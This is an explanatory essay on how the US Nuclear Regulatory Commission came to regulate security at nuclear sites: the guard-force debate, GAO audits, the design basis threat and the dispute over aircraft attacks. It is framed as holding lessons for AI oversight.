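# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Handles Security and Safeguards, and What Its Record Suggests for Overseeing AI

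## Why a civilian safety agency became responsible for nuclear security

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US agency that licenses and inspects civilian uses of nuclear energy. It opened in January 1975. Five commissioners lead it, appointed by the president for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A company or institution needs an NRC licence to run a power reactor, make reactor fuel or use certain radioactive materials. Licence holders, called licensees, run their own sites, hire their own staff and must meet the conditions the NRC attaches to the licence.

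Those conditions cover accidents and attacks. The NRC uses "safety" to mean operating a site in a way that protects public health and the environment, and "security" to mean protecting it from people who want to steal nuclear material or deliberately cause a release of radiation. It uses "safeguards" to mean the measures that detect and prevent theft or loss of special nuclear material, the legal name for plutonium and enriched uranium. In the 1970s officials used "safeguards" more loosely, for protection against both theft and sabotage, and the word has that wider meaning in titles from that decade.

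Sabotage and theft mostly threaten different kinds of sites. Commercial power reactors use uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, so the main concern there is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could endanger the public through radiation. At fuel plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the main concern is theft, because a group that stole enough of either could try to build a weapon.

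Guarding against attackers takes different knowledge from guarding against accidents. Engineers can study the physical causes of a pipe break in advance, but an attacker chooses the place and time. The NRC's record of about fifty years is evidence of whether an agency set up mainly to prevent accidents can also guard well against attacks. That record is relevant to AI oversight because a civilian overseer would probably have to combine safety rules with national-security duties.

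### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Before 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. One critic likened this to letting "the fox guard the henhouse", according to the NRC's own short history. The conflict affected how the AEC handled safety findings. When small-scale experiments in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work as designed, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was then seeking support for a new type of reactor and would not have welcomed a safety controversy.

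The AEC also had far fewer regulators than other staff. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), its report on the bill that split the agency, counted 1,400 regulatory staff out of 7,439. Regulation received 14 percent of the AEC's budget that year for developing and regulating civilian reactors, up from under 4 percent in 1969.

The oil embargo of 1973 increased support for splitting the AEC. President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, and presumably license them faster, while critics of the industry wanted a regulator with no stake in its growth. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) abolished the AEC and divided its work. The laboratories and the weapons programme went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which later became part of the Department of Energy (DOE), and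 licensing and regulation went to the NRC.

Responsibility for security could have gone to either ERDA or the NRC. ERDA kept the job of protecting its own sites and had inherited the government's experience of guarding nuclear weapons. But the AEC had used its regulations to require protection at privately run sites, so responsibility for those sites passed to the NRC along with the power to license them.

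The Senate committee had a more specific reason for writing the duty into law. An internal AEC study had found the protection of privately held explosive material "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft, partly because safeguards got lower priority than reactor safety. An earlier audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found some of this material in a prefabricated steel building that an intruder could easily breach. The auditors also found that the AEC had been slow to act on its own 1971 recommendations. Terrorists had murdered Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics, nuclear experts were warning publicly that a crude bomb was not very hard to make, and a fuel plant in Pennsylvania had failed to account for a large amount of enriched uranium in the 1960s.

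The expected size of the industry made all this look urgent. The AEC projected growth from 43 reactors to about 1,000 by 2000, and the head of its weapons programmes told the committee that private companies would someday hold more plutonium than the government, including what was in its weapons. That forecast was badly wrong, but the NRC's security duties date from that period.

The committee proposed a separate bureau for nuclear materials security, equal in rank to reactor safety and reporting directly to the commissioners, arguing that a serious mishap in either field could be catastrophic. The final act was weaker. It created an Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards to handle both accidents and thefts at fuel plants and in transport, and left the review of safeguards at reactors to the reactor office. Both offices were therefore responsible for safety as well as security.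 The agency set up its present security office, the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, only after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### The case against federal guards

The act left open who should do the guarding. Witnesses at congressional hearings had suggested that the public interest was too great to leave the job to companies' hired guards, so the act required the new safeguards office to assess the need for and feasibility of a security agency inside the NRC, and to report within a year.

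The NRC's *Security Agency Study* (1976) reached Congress in August 1976, some months late. NRC staff compared two options. Licensees could keep employing guards, with local police helping in an emergency, or the NRC could run its own federal guard force. *Issues Related to Choosing a Guard Force Structure* (Higinbotham, Weinstock and colleagues, 1975), from work at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had included another option, in which sites would hire local police officers much as airports did.

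The NRC staff scored private and federal guards on 16 criteria, including alertness, physical fitness, weapons, arrest powers and workforce stability. They found no significant difference on any except adherence to requirements, the chain of command in a crisis, and how well guards would fit into normal plant operations. The staff thought the arguments might favour private guards overall, since federal guards at a commercial plant would leave people unsure who was in charge, but they declined to claim a clear advantage for either side. They argued mainly that a guard's quality depends on selection, training, equipment and instructions, all of which the NRC could prescribe as easily for private guards as for federal ones.

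The size of a federal guard force was another major objection. For an industry of about 150 reactors and 10 fuel sites, the staff estimated that the force would need some 6,000 guards and perhaps 1,000 support staff. The whole NRC then had about 2,250 people, so most of the agency's employees would have been guards. Stricter inspection of private guards would cost far less, about $4 million a year for the industry the staff expected by 1985.

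Both federal and private guards faced legal obstacles. The NRC could arm its own employees only for their "official duties", so a federal force would have needed a new law. Private guards needed federal legislation before they could carry automatic weapons, and they had to follow each state's gun laws when escorting a shipment. They could arrest someone only if that person had in fact committed a felony, whereas a police officer needed only a reasonable belief. The staff thought Congress could fix such problems as easily for private guards as for federal ones. They accepted that shipments might need federal escorts if private ones could not get the weapons, but in that case they preferred to expand ERDA's existing transport force.

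The staff also considered whether soldiers, US marshals or the FBI could stand by to rescue a site under attack. They concluded that this would distort those agencies' main work and would require new legislation. Nobody could promise that a large force would arrive within minutes of an alarm, so the people and barriers on site had to hold out until help came. The staff noted that barriers and detectors were more predictable than guards.

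The recommendation was therefore to use private guards, whom the NRC would ensure were "properly qualified, trained and certified", rather than a federal force. Since then, licensees at commercial nuclear sites have hired and paid the guards, while the NRC has written the rules and carried out inspections.

The weakness in the staff's reasoning is that they compared an upgraded private force with an ideal federal one, and neither existed. They said openly that they had not tried to judge whether existing protection was adequate. The NRC's own contractors had judged it, and found it poor. The US Marshals Service reported high turnover, poor background checks, little training and weak legal authority among the guards at nuclear sites. The International Association of Chiefs of Police found that police could send enough officers to a plant but that nobody had arranged how they would work together.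 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory concluded that guards and equipment could not counter even the lowest of the three threats it considered. These findings are compatible with the study's conclusion, which depended on the NRC writing and enforcing demanding rules, something it had not yet done in 1976.

Evidence on theft supported the same conclusion. Early that year the NRC, joined by ERDA, began reviewing 15 licensed sites that held significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The reviewers asked whether each site could stop a single dishonest employee, and whether it could stop a small armed group with inside help. The agencies' *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977) reported that eight sites could stop both, five could stop one and two could stop neither. Licensees were generally complying with the rules, but the rules had never specified what threat a site had to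 stop. The team also examined three ERDA sites for comparison and found no proof that the government protected its own sites better. All three needed better ways to prevent diversion, and the team doubted that the defences at one of them would stop an insider.

Several licensees, notably the larger companies, also told the task force that government should be responsible for defending against a determined violent assault, a complaint that has persisted since. Some were worried enough to consider giving up work with such material. The task force still recommended preparing for these assaults, but conceded that no private site could promise protection beyond some level of force. NRC rules do excuse licensees from defending against enemies of the United States.

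### Six power plants in 1976

GAO tested the private-guard model in practice, where it was weakest. Its auditors accompanied NRC inspectors to six power plants. In April 1977, GAO's acting head, Robert F. Keller (1977), told Congress in *Security at Nuclear Powerplants* that security there was "at best, inadequate". One plant had alarmed gates, infrared beams, cameras, computerised door locks and a hardened guardhouse, while another relied chiefly on an eight-foot fence topped with barbed wire.

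The guard forces also varied widely. Two gave recruits 120 hours of training before they started work, and one gave them four hours. Three plants lost between 35 and 48 percent of their guards in a year, and each one who left knew something about the plant's defences. During one night visit, a guard could not aim a camera where the inspector asked. When the inspector then set off a door alarm, nobody came, and staff in the guardhouse said everyone was too busy. At another plant, a guard said his colleagues did not know where the control room was because they were not allowed inside.

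GAO looked at only six plants and did not claim to know how likely an attack was, but its findings agree with the NRC's own. In February 1976 the agency had begun special inspections of every operating plant, after an internal memorandum proposed that plants be able to withstand, at minimum, an attack by several outsiders helped by one insider. Inspectors found weaknesses at all 43 sites. Headquarters picked the nine worst, listed about 80 faults there and had the utilities correct about 50 that were both significant and easy to fix. NRC officials told the auditors that perhaps none of the 43 could withstand the proposed minimum attack.

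Keller traced the trouble to the failure of both the AEC and the NRC to tell utilities what kind of attack they had to withstand, including the number of attackers and their weapons and knowledge. (The NRC later called such a standard the design basis threat.) Without it, each utility in effect chose its own level of protection. Four NRC reviewers, engineers or physicists by background and mostly without security training, then approved the utilities' plans with no written criteria and seldom saw the plants. Inspectors could cite a utility only for breaking its own plan. They cited one utility for broken cameras, while others that had no cameras broke no rule. An inspector who found a reactor control room unlocked and without an alarm could report it, but could not cite the utility unless its plan required those protections.

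GAO had warned the AEC about the missing standard in October 1974. The AEC replied that new regulations were on the way and proposed them that November. The NRC published the final rule in February 1977, shortly after asking GAO for a briefing on its findings, and blamed the delay on reorganisation and more pressing work. The rule defined the threat as a well-armed and well-trained team of several outsiders assisted by one insider, or an insider acting alone. It also required two barriers around vital equipment, searches at the entrance, continuously monitored alarms, and a nominal ten armed people on site, at least five of them guards.

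The NRC generally agreed with the audit but rejected one recommendation. GAO wanted immediate interim steps at every operating plant, such as warning managers of serious gaps, adding guards and improving coordination with local police. The NRC replied that the new rule was sufficient interim action, and that no intelligence or investigative agency knew of a group in the country with the motive, skill and resources to attack a reactor. GAO answered that utilities had until August 1978 to install some of the most important equipment.

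The NRC had good reason to think a harmful attack was unlikely. Most of the 62 incidents at commercial plants between January 1975 and September 1976 were vague telephone bomb threats. Sandia Laboratories, under federal contract, had concluded that even successful sabotage would very probably cause no early deaths, though in the worst case it could be as severe as the worst reactor accident. Still, the agency had just decided that utilities should prepare for an attack that nobody was known to be planning. If prudence justified that rule, it seems also to have justified the cheaper steps while the building work went on.

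The new rule did least about the guards. In testimony the following month, GAO's *Nuclear Powerplant Security* (1977) pointed out that the rule still did not specify how utilities should improve the quality of their guard forces, which the April report had called the greatest single shortcoming. The NRC had also made guard quality a condition of its decision to reject a federal force. The agency moved slowly. At an advisory meeting in February 1978, NRC staff and advisers blamed guard turnover on wages that were in some cases lower than a janitor's. That April, the agency sent every reactor licensee a draft, *NUREG 0219 (Generic Letter 78-13)* (1978), on how guards should be selected, trained and equipped.

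Uhrig (1979), an executive of Florida Power & Light, argued in *Domestic Safeguards in the Nuclear Industry* that the NRC had no adequate legal basis for requiring plants to defend themselves with deadly force, and that it had been vague about pursuing and detaining intruders. Carl Walske, who led the industry's trade association, made a similar complaint, and the NRC replied that its authority was sufficient, citing the 1976 study. Guard certification took longer to settle. A report on guard-force problems catalogued by the federal criminal-justice library NCJRS (1981) still discussed federal licensing or certification of guards as a possible change, five years after the study had proposed certification as part of the solution.

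*Guarding America*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service survey of critical infrastructure protection, found federal training requirements for only two groups of guards, airport screeners and the guards at nuclear sites.

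## How intelligence becomes a threat standard

Since 1979, NRC regulations have included a design basis threat, the standard for the attack a licensee must withstand. The NRC calls each attribute of the attackers, such as their number, training, weapons or tactics, an adversary characteristic. The standard has separate versions for sabotage and theft. Both apply to the few fuel plants that hold enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but only the sabotage version applies to power reactors.

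GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit of how the NRC sets the sabotage standard, points out that plants design their defences around that standard. Their ability to stop a real attack therefore depends largely on how closely it resembles the one the NRC described. The standard reflects the level of protection the NRC considers adequate, rather than the worst attack anyone can imagine.

NRC staff are supposed to judge what attackers could do, and the five commissioners then decide how much of that a private company should have to stop. Critics mostly argue that the agency has mixed these two questions.

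### Working from other agencies' intelligence

The NRC collects no intelligence of its own. A small branch in its security office, now called the Intelligence Liaison and Threat Assessment Branch, reads what other agencies collect. NRC's *Threat Assessment*, a public summary of this work, lists the FBI, the CIA, DOE, the Department of Homeland Security, the Customs Service and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the branch's regular contacts. The branch's staff go through thousands of messages, study finished intelligence reports and talk to analysts elsewhere, according to NRC's *Protecting Our Nation*, issued for the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks.

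This dependence limits what the NRC can share, even with its auditors. When GAO asked for documents, the NRC blacked out passages containing other agencies' classified information and then had to ask those agencies for permission to show them, which one agency refused.

The branch uses this material partly to give warnings. A duty officer is always on call, and the Information Assessment Team, an on-call group from headquarters and the regional offices, assesses every reported threat to a licensed site or activity. If a threat looks credible, the team's intelligence staff work with the NRC's physical security specialists to recommend protective steps. The NRC can then send licensees a non-public advisory. The branch also helps the FBI and DOE judge whether people offering to sell nuclear material really have any.

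NRC staff also regularly review whether the design basis threat still fits the evidence. They report to the commissioners every twelve months, instead of every six as they did at the time of GAO's audit. They suspended these reviews after September 11 while they rewrote the standard, and resumed them in October 2003. If they receive important information between reviews, they are supposed to tell the commissioners at once.

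The NRC staff have little evidence of what attackers might do at an American nuclear plant. NRC and intelligence officials told GAO that they knew of no specific plan to attack a nuclear plant, although the September 11 plotters had considered nuclear plants in their original plan. The staff therefore have to extrapolate from other terrorist attacks, most of which happened abroad and few of which hit anything resembling a guarded reactor.

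### Screening the evidence

In 1999 the staff began developing a screening process to make those inferences more consistent. The first step removes any characteristic that the standard already contains or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group.

Staff then look more closely at what remains. They ask whether the groups that have used a weapon or tactic operate internationally or in the United States, or only in another country. They ask whether the attack took place in a stable society or during a civil war, because they think terrorists would find it harder to stay hidden and get supplies in the United States than in a country at war. They consider how often terrorists have used the weapon or tactic, and how easily someone could get the weapon on the open or black market. They also look at the target and the motive. An assault on a well-guarded site is better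 evidence of how terrorists might attack a nuclear plant than the 2002 seizure of a Moscow theatre.

If doubts remain, staff go back to the intelligence agencies for more information. They also consult DOE, which sets its own threat standard for the sites it runs, and seek comments from the industry and state governments. The security office reviews the staff's recommendations before the commissioners vote on them.

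GAO called this process "generally logical and well defined", which seems fair, because staff apply the same questions to every weapon and leave a record of their reasoning. The process also brings some policy into the analysis from the start. The test about foreign armies resembles a 1967 rule that excuses licensees from defending against an "enemy of the United States". At the initial screening, staff have to consider both whether a terrorist group could get the weapon, which depends on the evidence, and whether the weapon belongs to the kind of war that only governments should fight, which is partly a legal question.

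### The revisions that followed the attacks of 1993 and 2001

The NRC revised the standard twice between 1979 and GAO's audit. In 1993, terrorists detonated a vehicle bomb at the World Trade Center, and an intruder drove onto the site of a nuclear power plant. The NRC responded by adding vehicle bombs to the attacks that plants must withstand.

The September 11 attacks prompted a much broader revision. NRC staff completed assessments of vehicle bombs in October 2002 and of other adversary characteristics in November. In January 2003 they sent a draft standard to the industry, other federal agencies and the governments of affected states, and then met with them to hear comments. The staff made final recommendations in April, the commissioners approved the standard with changes, and the NRC imposed it by order on April 29. The new standard assumed more attackers, a longer and more precise list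 of weapons, and a larger vehicle bomb.

From November 2004 to January 2006, GAO's auditors examined how much of the final standard came from the intelligence. They compared the old standard with the January draft, the April recommendations and the final version, and read the industry's written comments and the commissioners' votes. They also interviewed the threat staff, officials at the FBI and Homeland Security, and three of the four commissioners who had voted. The public version of the audit leaves out the number of attackers and the names of weapons, which the NRC protects from disclosure.

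| Part of the standard | Staff recommendation, April 2003 | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | More, within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Larger than before, but smaller than in the January draft | Accepted |
| Weapons | A longer list, without several that the industry had opposed | Removed two more |
| Weight each attacker carries | A limit that allows for the need to move quickly | Lowered the limit |
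| Help from an insider | Active or passive | Kept both, but accepted employee screening as a way to make active help less likely |

The number of attackers followed the staff's analysis most closely. The staff looked at the size of terrorist groups worldwide and chose a number that most known cells would match. They considered a higher number but decided that a larger group would be more likely to get caught while preparing. They also concluded that several cells, like those of September 11, would not necessarily all attack one plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information contradicting this, though they stressed how uncertain any such estimate was.

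### What changed after the industry objected

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb in the January draft. It argued that terrorists were unlikely to use one so large, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some sites lacked the land to put barriers far enough away. It proposed a smaller bomb, and the staff adopted its figure, explaining that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft and that including one would not be reasonable or practical. By judging what was practical as well as what terrorists were likely to do, the staff had started to make a decision that belonged to the commissioners.

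The NEI also objected to including several weapons in the standard. It estimated that defending against one of them would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially and up to $2 million a year after that. Staff dropped a number of these weapons because terrorists had rarely used them in armed assaults, or had used them little even though they were easy to get. But staff recommended including some of the same weapons in the standard for fuel plants that hold bomb material.

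NRC officials had reasons to treat the two kinds of site differently. Stolen bomb material could do far more harm than sabotage at a reactor, and thieves would need to be more capable because they would have to fight their way out as well as in. But the harm a theft could do is not evidence of which weapons terrorists can obtain, so intelligence alone cannot explain the difference between the two lists.

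The NRC staff did not accept every industry argument. They kept the violent insider in the standard even though the industry put the cost of defending against one at $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staffing, and said it had found no cost-effective defence.

The head of the threat staff told GAO that the NRC had made no change based solely on the industry's views, and other officials pointed to continuing internal analysis. GAO still concluded that the staff had adopted changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed". In its formal finding, GAO said more cautiously that the process had created the opportunity for industry influence on the threat assessment, and the appearance of it.

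Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, testified before the House subcommittee that had asked for the audit. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, she called GAO's findings "shocking" and described them as evidence of inappropriate influence. That is a stronger claim than GAO established. Its auditors showed that the bomb size in the recommendations matched the industry's figure and that the same people analysed intelligence and heard the industry's complaints, but they could not show why any analyst had changed a recommendation.

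The NRC explained that it normally finishes its own assessment before asking for comments. In 2003 it did both at once to issue the new standard faster, which is understandable so soon after September 11, but it had since returned to the usual order. GAO thought this was not enough, because threat assessment is continuous and analysts would keep meeting the industry between revisions. It recommended that another office handle all such contacts, and the NRC agreed. In June 2006 the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, wrote to Congress that other branches of the security office now took the industry's comments (NRC, 2006).

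### One weapon from intelligence to vote

The treatment of one weapon, which GAO did not name, shows where evidence stopped determining the threat standard. Terrorists had used the weapon widely around the world since the 1970s, so the staff judged it plausible for an attack on an American plant and included it in the January draft.

The NEI objected to this weapon and several others, arguing that they would indicate an attack by an enemy of the United States, which plants are not required to defend against. Staff removed some of the others but kept this one because the record of its use was so strong. Up to this point, the decision rested mainly on what terrorists had done.

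The commissioners then removed it, along with another weapon the staff had recommended. The memorandum setting out their decision gave no reason, but their individual written votes gave several. One commissioner thought the two weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the threat data made their use more likely, but wanted the staff to assess whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third voted to keep both, and told GAO that he supported one of them because he thought plants could afford the defence. By these accounts, the commissioners were applying their own views of the law, of what guards could manage and of cost, rather than disputing the staff's view of terrorists.

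The commissioners were entitled to do so. Somebody has to decide which threats a private company must pay to defend against, and politically appointed commissioners are better placed to decide that than intelligence analysts. GAO accepted this but objected that the commissioners had never agreed on how to decide. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006), testimony given to Congress that April, reported that individual commissioners had used "differing criteria", with some stressing cost and others practicality.

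Other changes were no better explained. Three commissioners wrote that the staff's figure for the weight each attacker could carry needed more study, and voted to lower it in the meantime. They accepted that background checks, drug tests, psychological evaluations and regular reviews of employees make an active insider less likely. They based this partly on what GAO called a "long-standing assumption" at the NRC.

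### The argument over written criteria

GAO recommended that the commissioners write down the factors they would use, and how they would weigh them, when deciding whether a threat was too much for private guards. The NRC refused. In his June letter, Diaz wrote that the Atomic Energy Act and the agency's regulations already bound the commissioners, that they had long experience with such decisions, and that detailed criteria could restrict them too much. The NRC's senior staff official had told GAO earlier that the voting record and accompanying memorandum explained the decisions well enough.

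The argument for discretion has some merit. Threats change in ways that nobody can list in advance, and a rigid formula might force the commissioners to include a weapon that guards could not reasonably be expected to face, or to leave out one that they could. But GAO had already answered that it wanted general criteria or definitions, not a detailed formula. The commissioners also seem to have seen a need for such criteria. When they approved the 2003 standard, they told the NRC's lawyers to draft a paper, for their approval, on what makes an attack the work of an enemy of the United States. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but not one for the commissioners to approve.

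Secrecy strengthens the case for criteria. The public cannot see which weapons the NRC considered or why it dropped them, and publishing this would help terrorists. Publishing general criteria would reveal much less. The criteria would also let Congress and the few outsiders with clearance check whether the commissioners had followed their own rules.

### The 2007 rule

Congress acted before GAO had finished. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat through a public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors. The factors included the events of September 11, attacks by several coordinated teams, suicide attacks, help from several employees, threats from water and air, large explosives and cyber threats.

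The NRC proposed a rule in November 2005 and published the final version, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), in March 2007. It read its duty to "consider" the factors narrowly, as requiring it to think about each one but not to put any of them into the rule. It still adopted many of them. The new text covered attackers working in several groups, attackers willing to "kill or be killed", a wider range of insider help, bombs carried by boat and cyber attack, which became an explicit part of the standard for the first time. The NRC added cyber attack after publishing its proposal, partly in response to a public comment.

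The NRC left other factors out of the text. It reasoned that fires result from an attack and are not a characteristic of attackers, and it had already ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. It dealt separately with emergency planning and shipments of spent fuel. It also excluded attacks from the air, because it regarded defending against them as the job of the military and other federal agencies. This was by far the most contentious choice. About 820 of the 919 comments favoured shields against aircraft.

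Some commenters argued that plants should be ready for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC replied that government reports counted the attack in different ways. One described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated the attack as a single act by four teams. To set its number, the NRC had analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the rare very large ones. It had looked separately at the few known attacks on protected sites and at terrorists' training manuals. This method is more careful than using the size of one famous attack, but it still assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones, few of whom targeted a nuclear plant.

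The rule did not settle the question of criteria. The NRC wrote that the standard reflected the attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend", and repeated that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive". It did clarify that an attack can be too much for a plant's guards without being the work of an enemy of the United States, so the NRC could make the standard tougher without breaching the 1967 rule. The agency said it had written that rule mainly with foreign armies in mind, at a time when people worried about an attack from Cuba.

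One of the five commissioners, Gregory Jaczko, voted against parts of the rule. In NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007), he wrote that the agency had "no publicly available criteria" for choosing which characteristics to include, and that it had not adequately defined "enemy of the state", its shorthand for the 1967 rule. He proposed a limit unrelated to cost, under which licensees would not have to defend against anything that only the military's own weapons could stop. This test is still general, but it is clearer than "reasonable", and it suggests that the commissioners could have written down a test without losing much freedom.

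His colleague Edward McGaffigan, who voted for the rule, replied to four outside groups that thought the standard too weak. He argued that the NRC could not base it on "worst-case speculation", and that a large team would probably attract attention while it trained. He also argued that the standard was not the limit of what plants could withstand, since the 64 reactor sites had several layers of barriers and about 8,000 security officers. His point about the barriers and guards is reasonable, but it does not explain how the commissioners chose the standard.

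GAO's public tracking page for *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) nonetheless marks the recommendation on criteria as "Closed - Implemented", citing the 2007 rule. This is hard to reconcile with the record. The NRC had rejected the recommendation in writing, and in the rule it repeated its objection to detailed criteria. GAO had asked for a list of the factors the commissioners would weigh and an explanation of how they would weigh them. The rule provided neither, though it made the line around enemies of the United States somewhat clearer.

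### Cost and the secret half of the standard

Some commenters suspected that by "reasonable" the NRC meant "affordable". The NRC denied this. It agreed that the law, as a federal appeals court had read it in 1987, did not allow it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and it said it had not done so in the 2007 rulemaking. But the 2007 rule largely made permanent the standard of 2003, and in 2003 at least one commissioner had considered whether plants could afford a defence. The staff had also asked the industry for cost estimates and passed a summary to the commissioners. This does not prove that cost determined the threat standard, but it makes the NRC's assurance about 2007 weak evidence of how the standard's contents were chosen.

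The form of the rule makes this harder to check. Its public text describes the attackers only in general terms. The specific weapons and other details are in separate documents, some classified and the rest protected as Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified security details. The NRC described these documents as guidance on how to comply, with no legal force of their own. It also said that cost could be a factor in the compliance details they describe, meaning the cost of different ways of meeting a requirement. But the same documents also list the weapons, so an outsider cannot tell whether cost has affected which ones are included.

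Both the public and the industry disliked this arrangement. Some commenters called it secret rulemaking, since the NRC could change what plants had to face without telling anyone outside. The industry wanted the documents made part of the rule so that it would have a say in any change. The NRC answered that anyone could comment usefully on the number of attackers or the size of bombs without knowing the secret figures. Commenters can propose their own figures this way, but they have no means of judging whether the NRC's are wrong.

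The two groups did not have equal access either. The NRC had shared drafts of the secret documents with the industry, and with New Jersey and Illinois, before the first deadline for public comments. It said companies needed the details to plan their defences, and that it had not used the documents to gather comments on the rule. A draft of the rule in the voting record also gave another reason, to get "specific comments" on the documents themselves, but the published version left this out.

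The NRC also changed the wording of the rule to give itself more flexibility. It deleted "several persons" and "small group", which it considered vague, and described how attackers might divide their forces. In the list of weapons, it replaced "up to and including" with "including", which removed the upper limit. The NRC can now revise the secret documents after one of its threat reviews without a new rulemaking, as long as the changes stay within the public text. It agreed to document its reasons whenever a change in the threat leads it to revise the documents, but it did not promise to publish those reasons.

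## Where the operator's duty to defend stops

A licensee must be able to defeat the attack described in the design basis threat, and the government is responsible for stopping anything worse. The AEC first set a limit of this kind in 1967, ten years before the NRC wrote its first threat standard.

### Cuba and the Turkey Point reactors

Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to the AEC to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared that Cuba might bomb the reactors. He argued for judging the danger over their expected life, from 1970 to 2011, rather than in 1967.

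The hearing panel admitted Siegel and asked the AEC's commissioners whether enemy attack was a proper subject. They said it was not. On February 9, 1967, the day before the panel heard argument on Siegel's request, they had approved a proposed rule excluding the subject. The panel then stopped Siegel from questioning witnesses about an attack and decided in favour of the construction permits.

The AEC adopted the rule that September. Its text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), excuses applicants from providing "design features or other measures" specifically to protect against attacks, including sabotage, by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The words "other person" later caused trouble because they could be read to cover a terrorist group.

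The AEC reasoned that a civilian industry could not predict what an enemy would do, let alone design against it. It also said the country had always left defense against such attacks to the military, so that all citizens shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the AEC did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings. It added that features built for accidents, such as massive containment structures and rapid shutdown systems, would also help in an attack.

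Siegel, acting as his own lawyer, challenged both the permits and the rule, and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The judges found that Congress had left the AEC unusually free to decide how to meet the goals of the Atomic Energy Act. They also found no sign that Congress had enemy attack in mind when it wrote the Act's standards on defence and public safety. In their reading, Congress expected a company to show that its plant was secure against the company's "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to do in 1984. The AEC had in effect decided that requiring such proof would stifle civilian nuclear power, and the judges held that it had the authority to do so.

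That reasoning works well for Cuban bombers but gives little guidance on criminals or terrorists, who are neither the company's own people nor a foreign army. The NRC included some of them in its 1977 threat standard. When it added vehicle bombs to the standard in 1994, the industry argued that the 1967 rule excused plants from defending against them. The NRC answered that building a barrier against a truck was practical and defending against a missile was not. From then on, the NRC's decisions depended mainly on what a company could practically do, and much less on who the attacker was.

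### The dispute over aircraft

The September 11 attacks raised the threat of a deliberate crash by a large airliner full of fuel, which guards could not fight. Holt and Andrews (2008) explained to Congress in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* that engineers had designed American reactors to withstand hurricanes and earthquakes, but that the requirements for those reactors did not take account of such a crash.

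Campaigners first asked for military help. Dan Hirsch, president of the California group Committee to Bridge the Gap, and another campaigner wrote to the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, urging him to ask the Pentagon for anti-aircraft weapons at nuclear plants and to request National Guard troops. Meserve replied that the NRC had acted immediately after the September 11 attacks and was reviewing its requirements and legal authority. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* calls this reply a "non-answer".

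In July 2004 the committee petitioned the NRC to require a defense that companies could build themselves. Shields of steel beams, with cables and netting strung between them, would stand at a distance from a plant's most important buildings. The committee called the design "beamhenge". The attorneys general of seven states, including New York, wrote in support.

The NRC rejected the shields in its 2007 rule on the threat standard. It reasoned that only military weapons could stop an aircraft, and that other departments would have to decide whether to deploy those weapons. A company would need time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and shooting it down could harm people living nearby. The NRC thought plants' existing plans for limiting damage were sufficient without shields. It based the exclusion on what private guards could reasonably do rather than on the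 1967 rule. GAO had made the same observation about the 2003 standard.

Several commenters replied that if private guards could not handle an air attack, the government should take over plant security. The NRC answered that it had no power to do this or to demand troops. It also repeated its staff's 1976 argument that a separate federal force would confuse the chain of command.

Other commenters asked the NRC to define where the company's responsibility ended and the government's began. The NRC called a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable" and preferred to have companies and agencies coordinate their plans. Leaving the boundary open makes sense once an attack has started, when everyone should help, but it works less well for deciding who should buy equipment beforehand, because each side can expect the other to pay.

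### Public Citizen v. NRC

The State of New York and two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and California's San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, sued the NRC, with California's support. In its brief, Public Citizen argued that the NRC should not base the threat standard on what a private guard force could be expected to defend against. The petitioners said this test did not ensure the adequate protection of the public that the law requires. They pointed out that the NRC had required barriers against trucks, which protect a plant without any guard firing a shot, and argued that it should treat aircraft the same way. They also argued, as some commenters had, that cost motivated the test.

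The petitioners lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Judge Cynthia Hall, writing for the majority, compared an airliner used as a weapon to a missile. Guards can fight people who arrive in a truck, but an airliner crash leaves no attackers to fight. In her reading, the NRC added a threat to the standard only if guards could actively engage it, and considered barriers only after that. The 1994 truck barriers did not help the petitioners' case, because the NRC had adopted them as an extra precaution beyond adequate protection. Hall found no evidence that cost had driven the decision.

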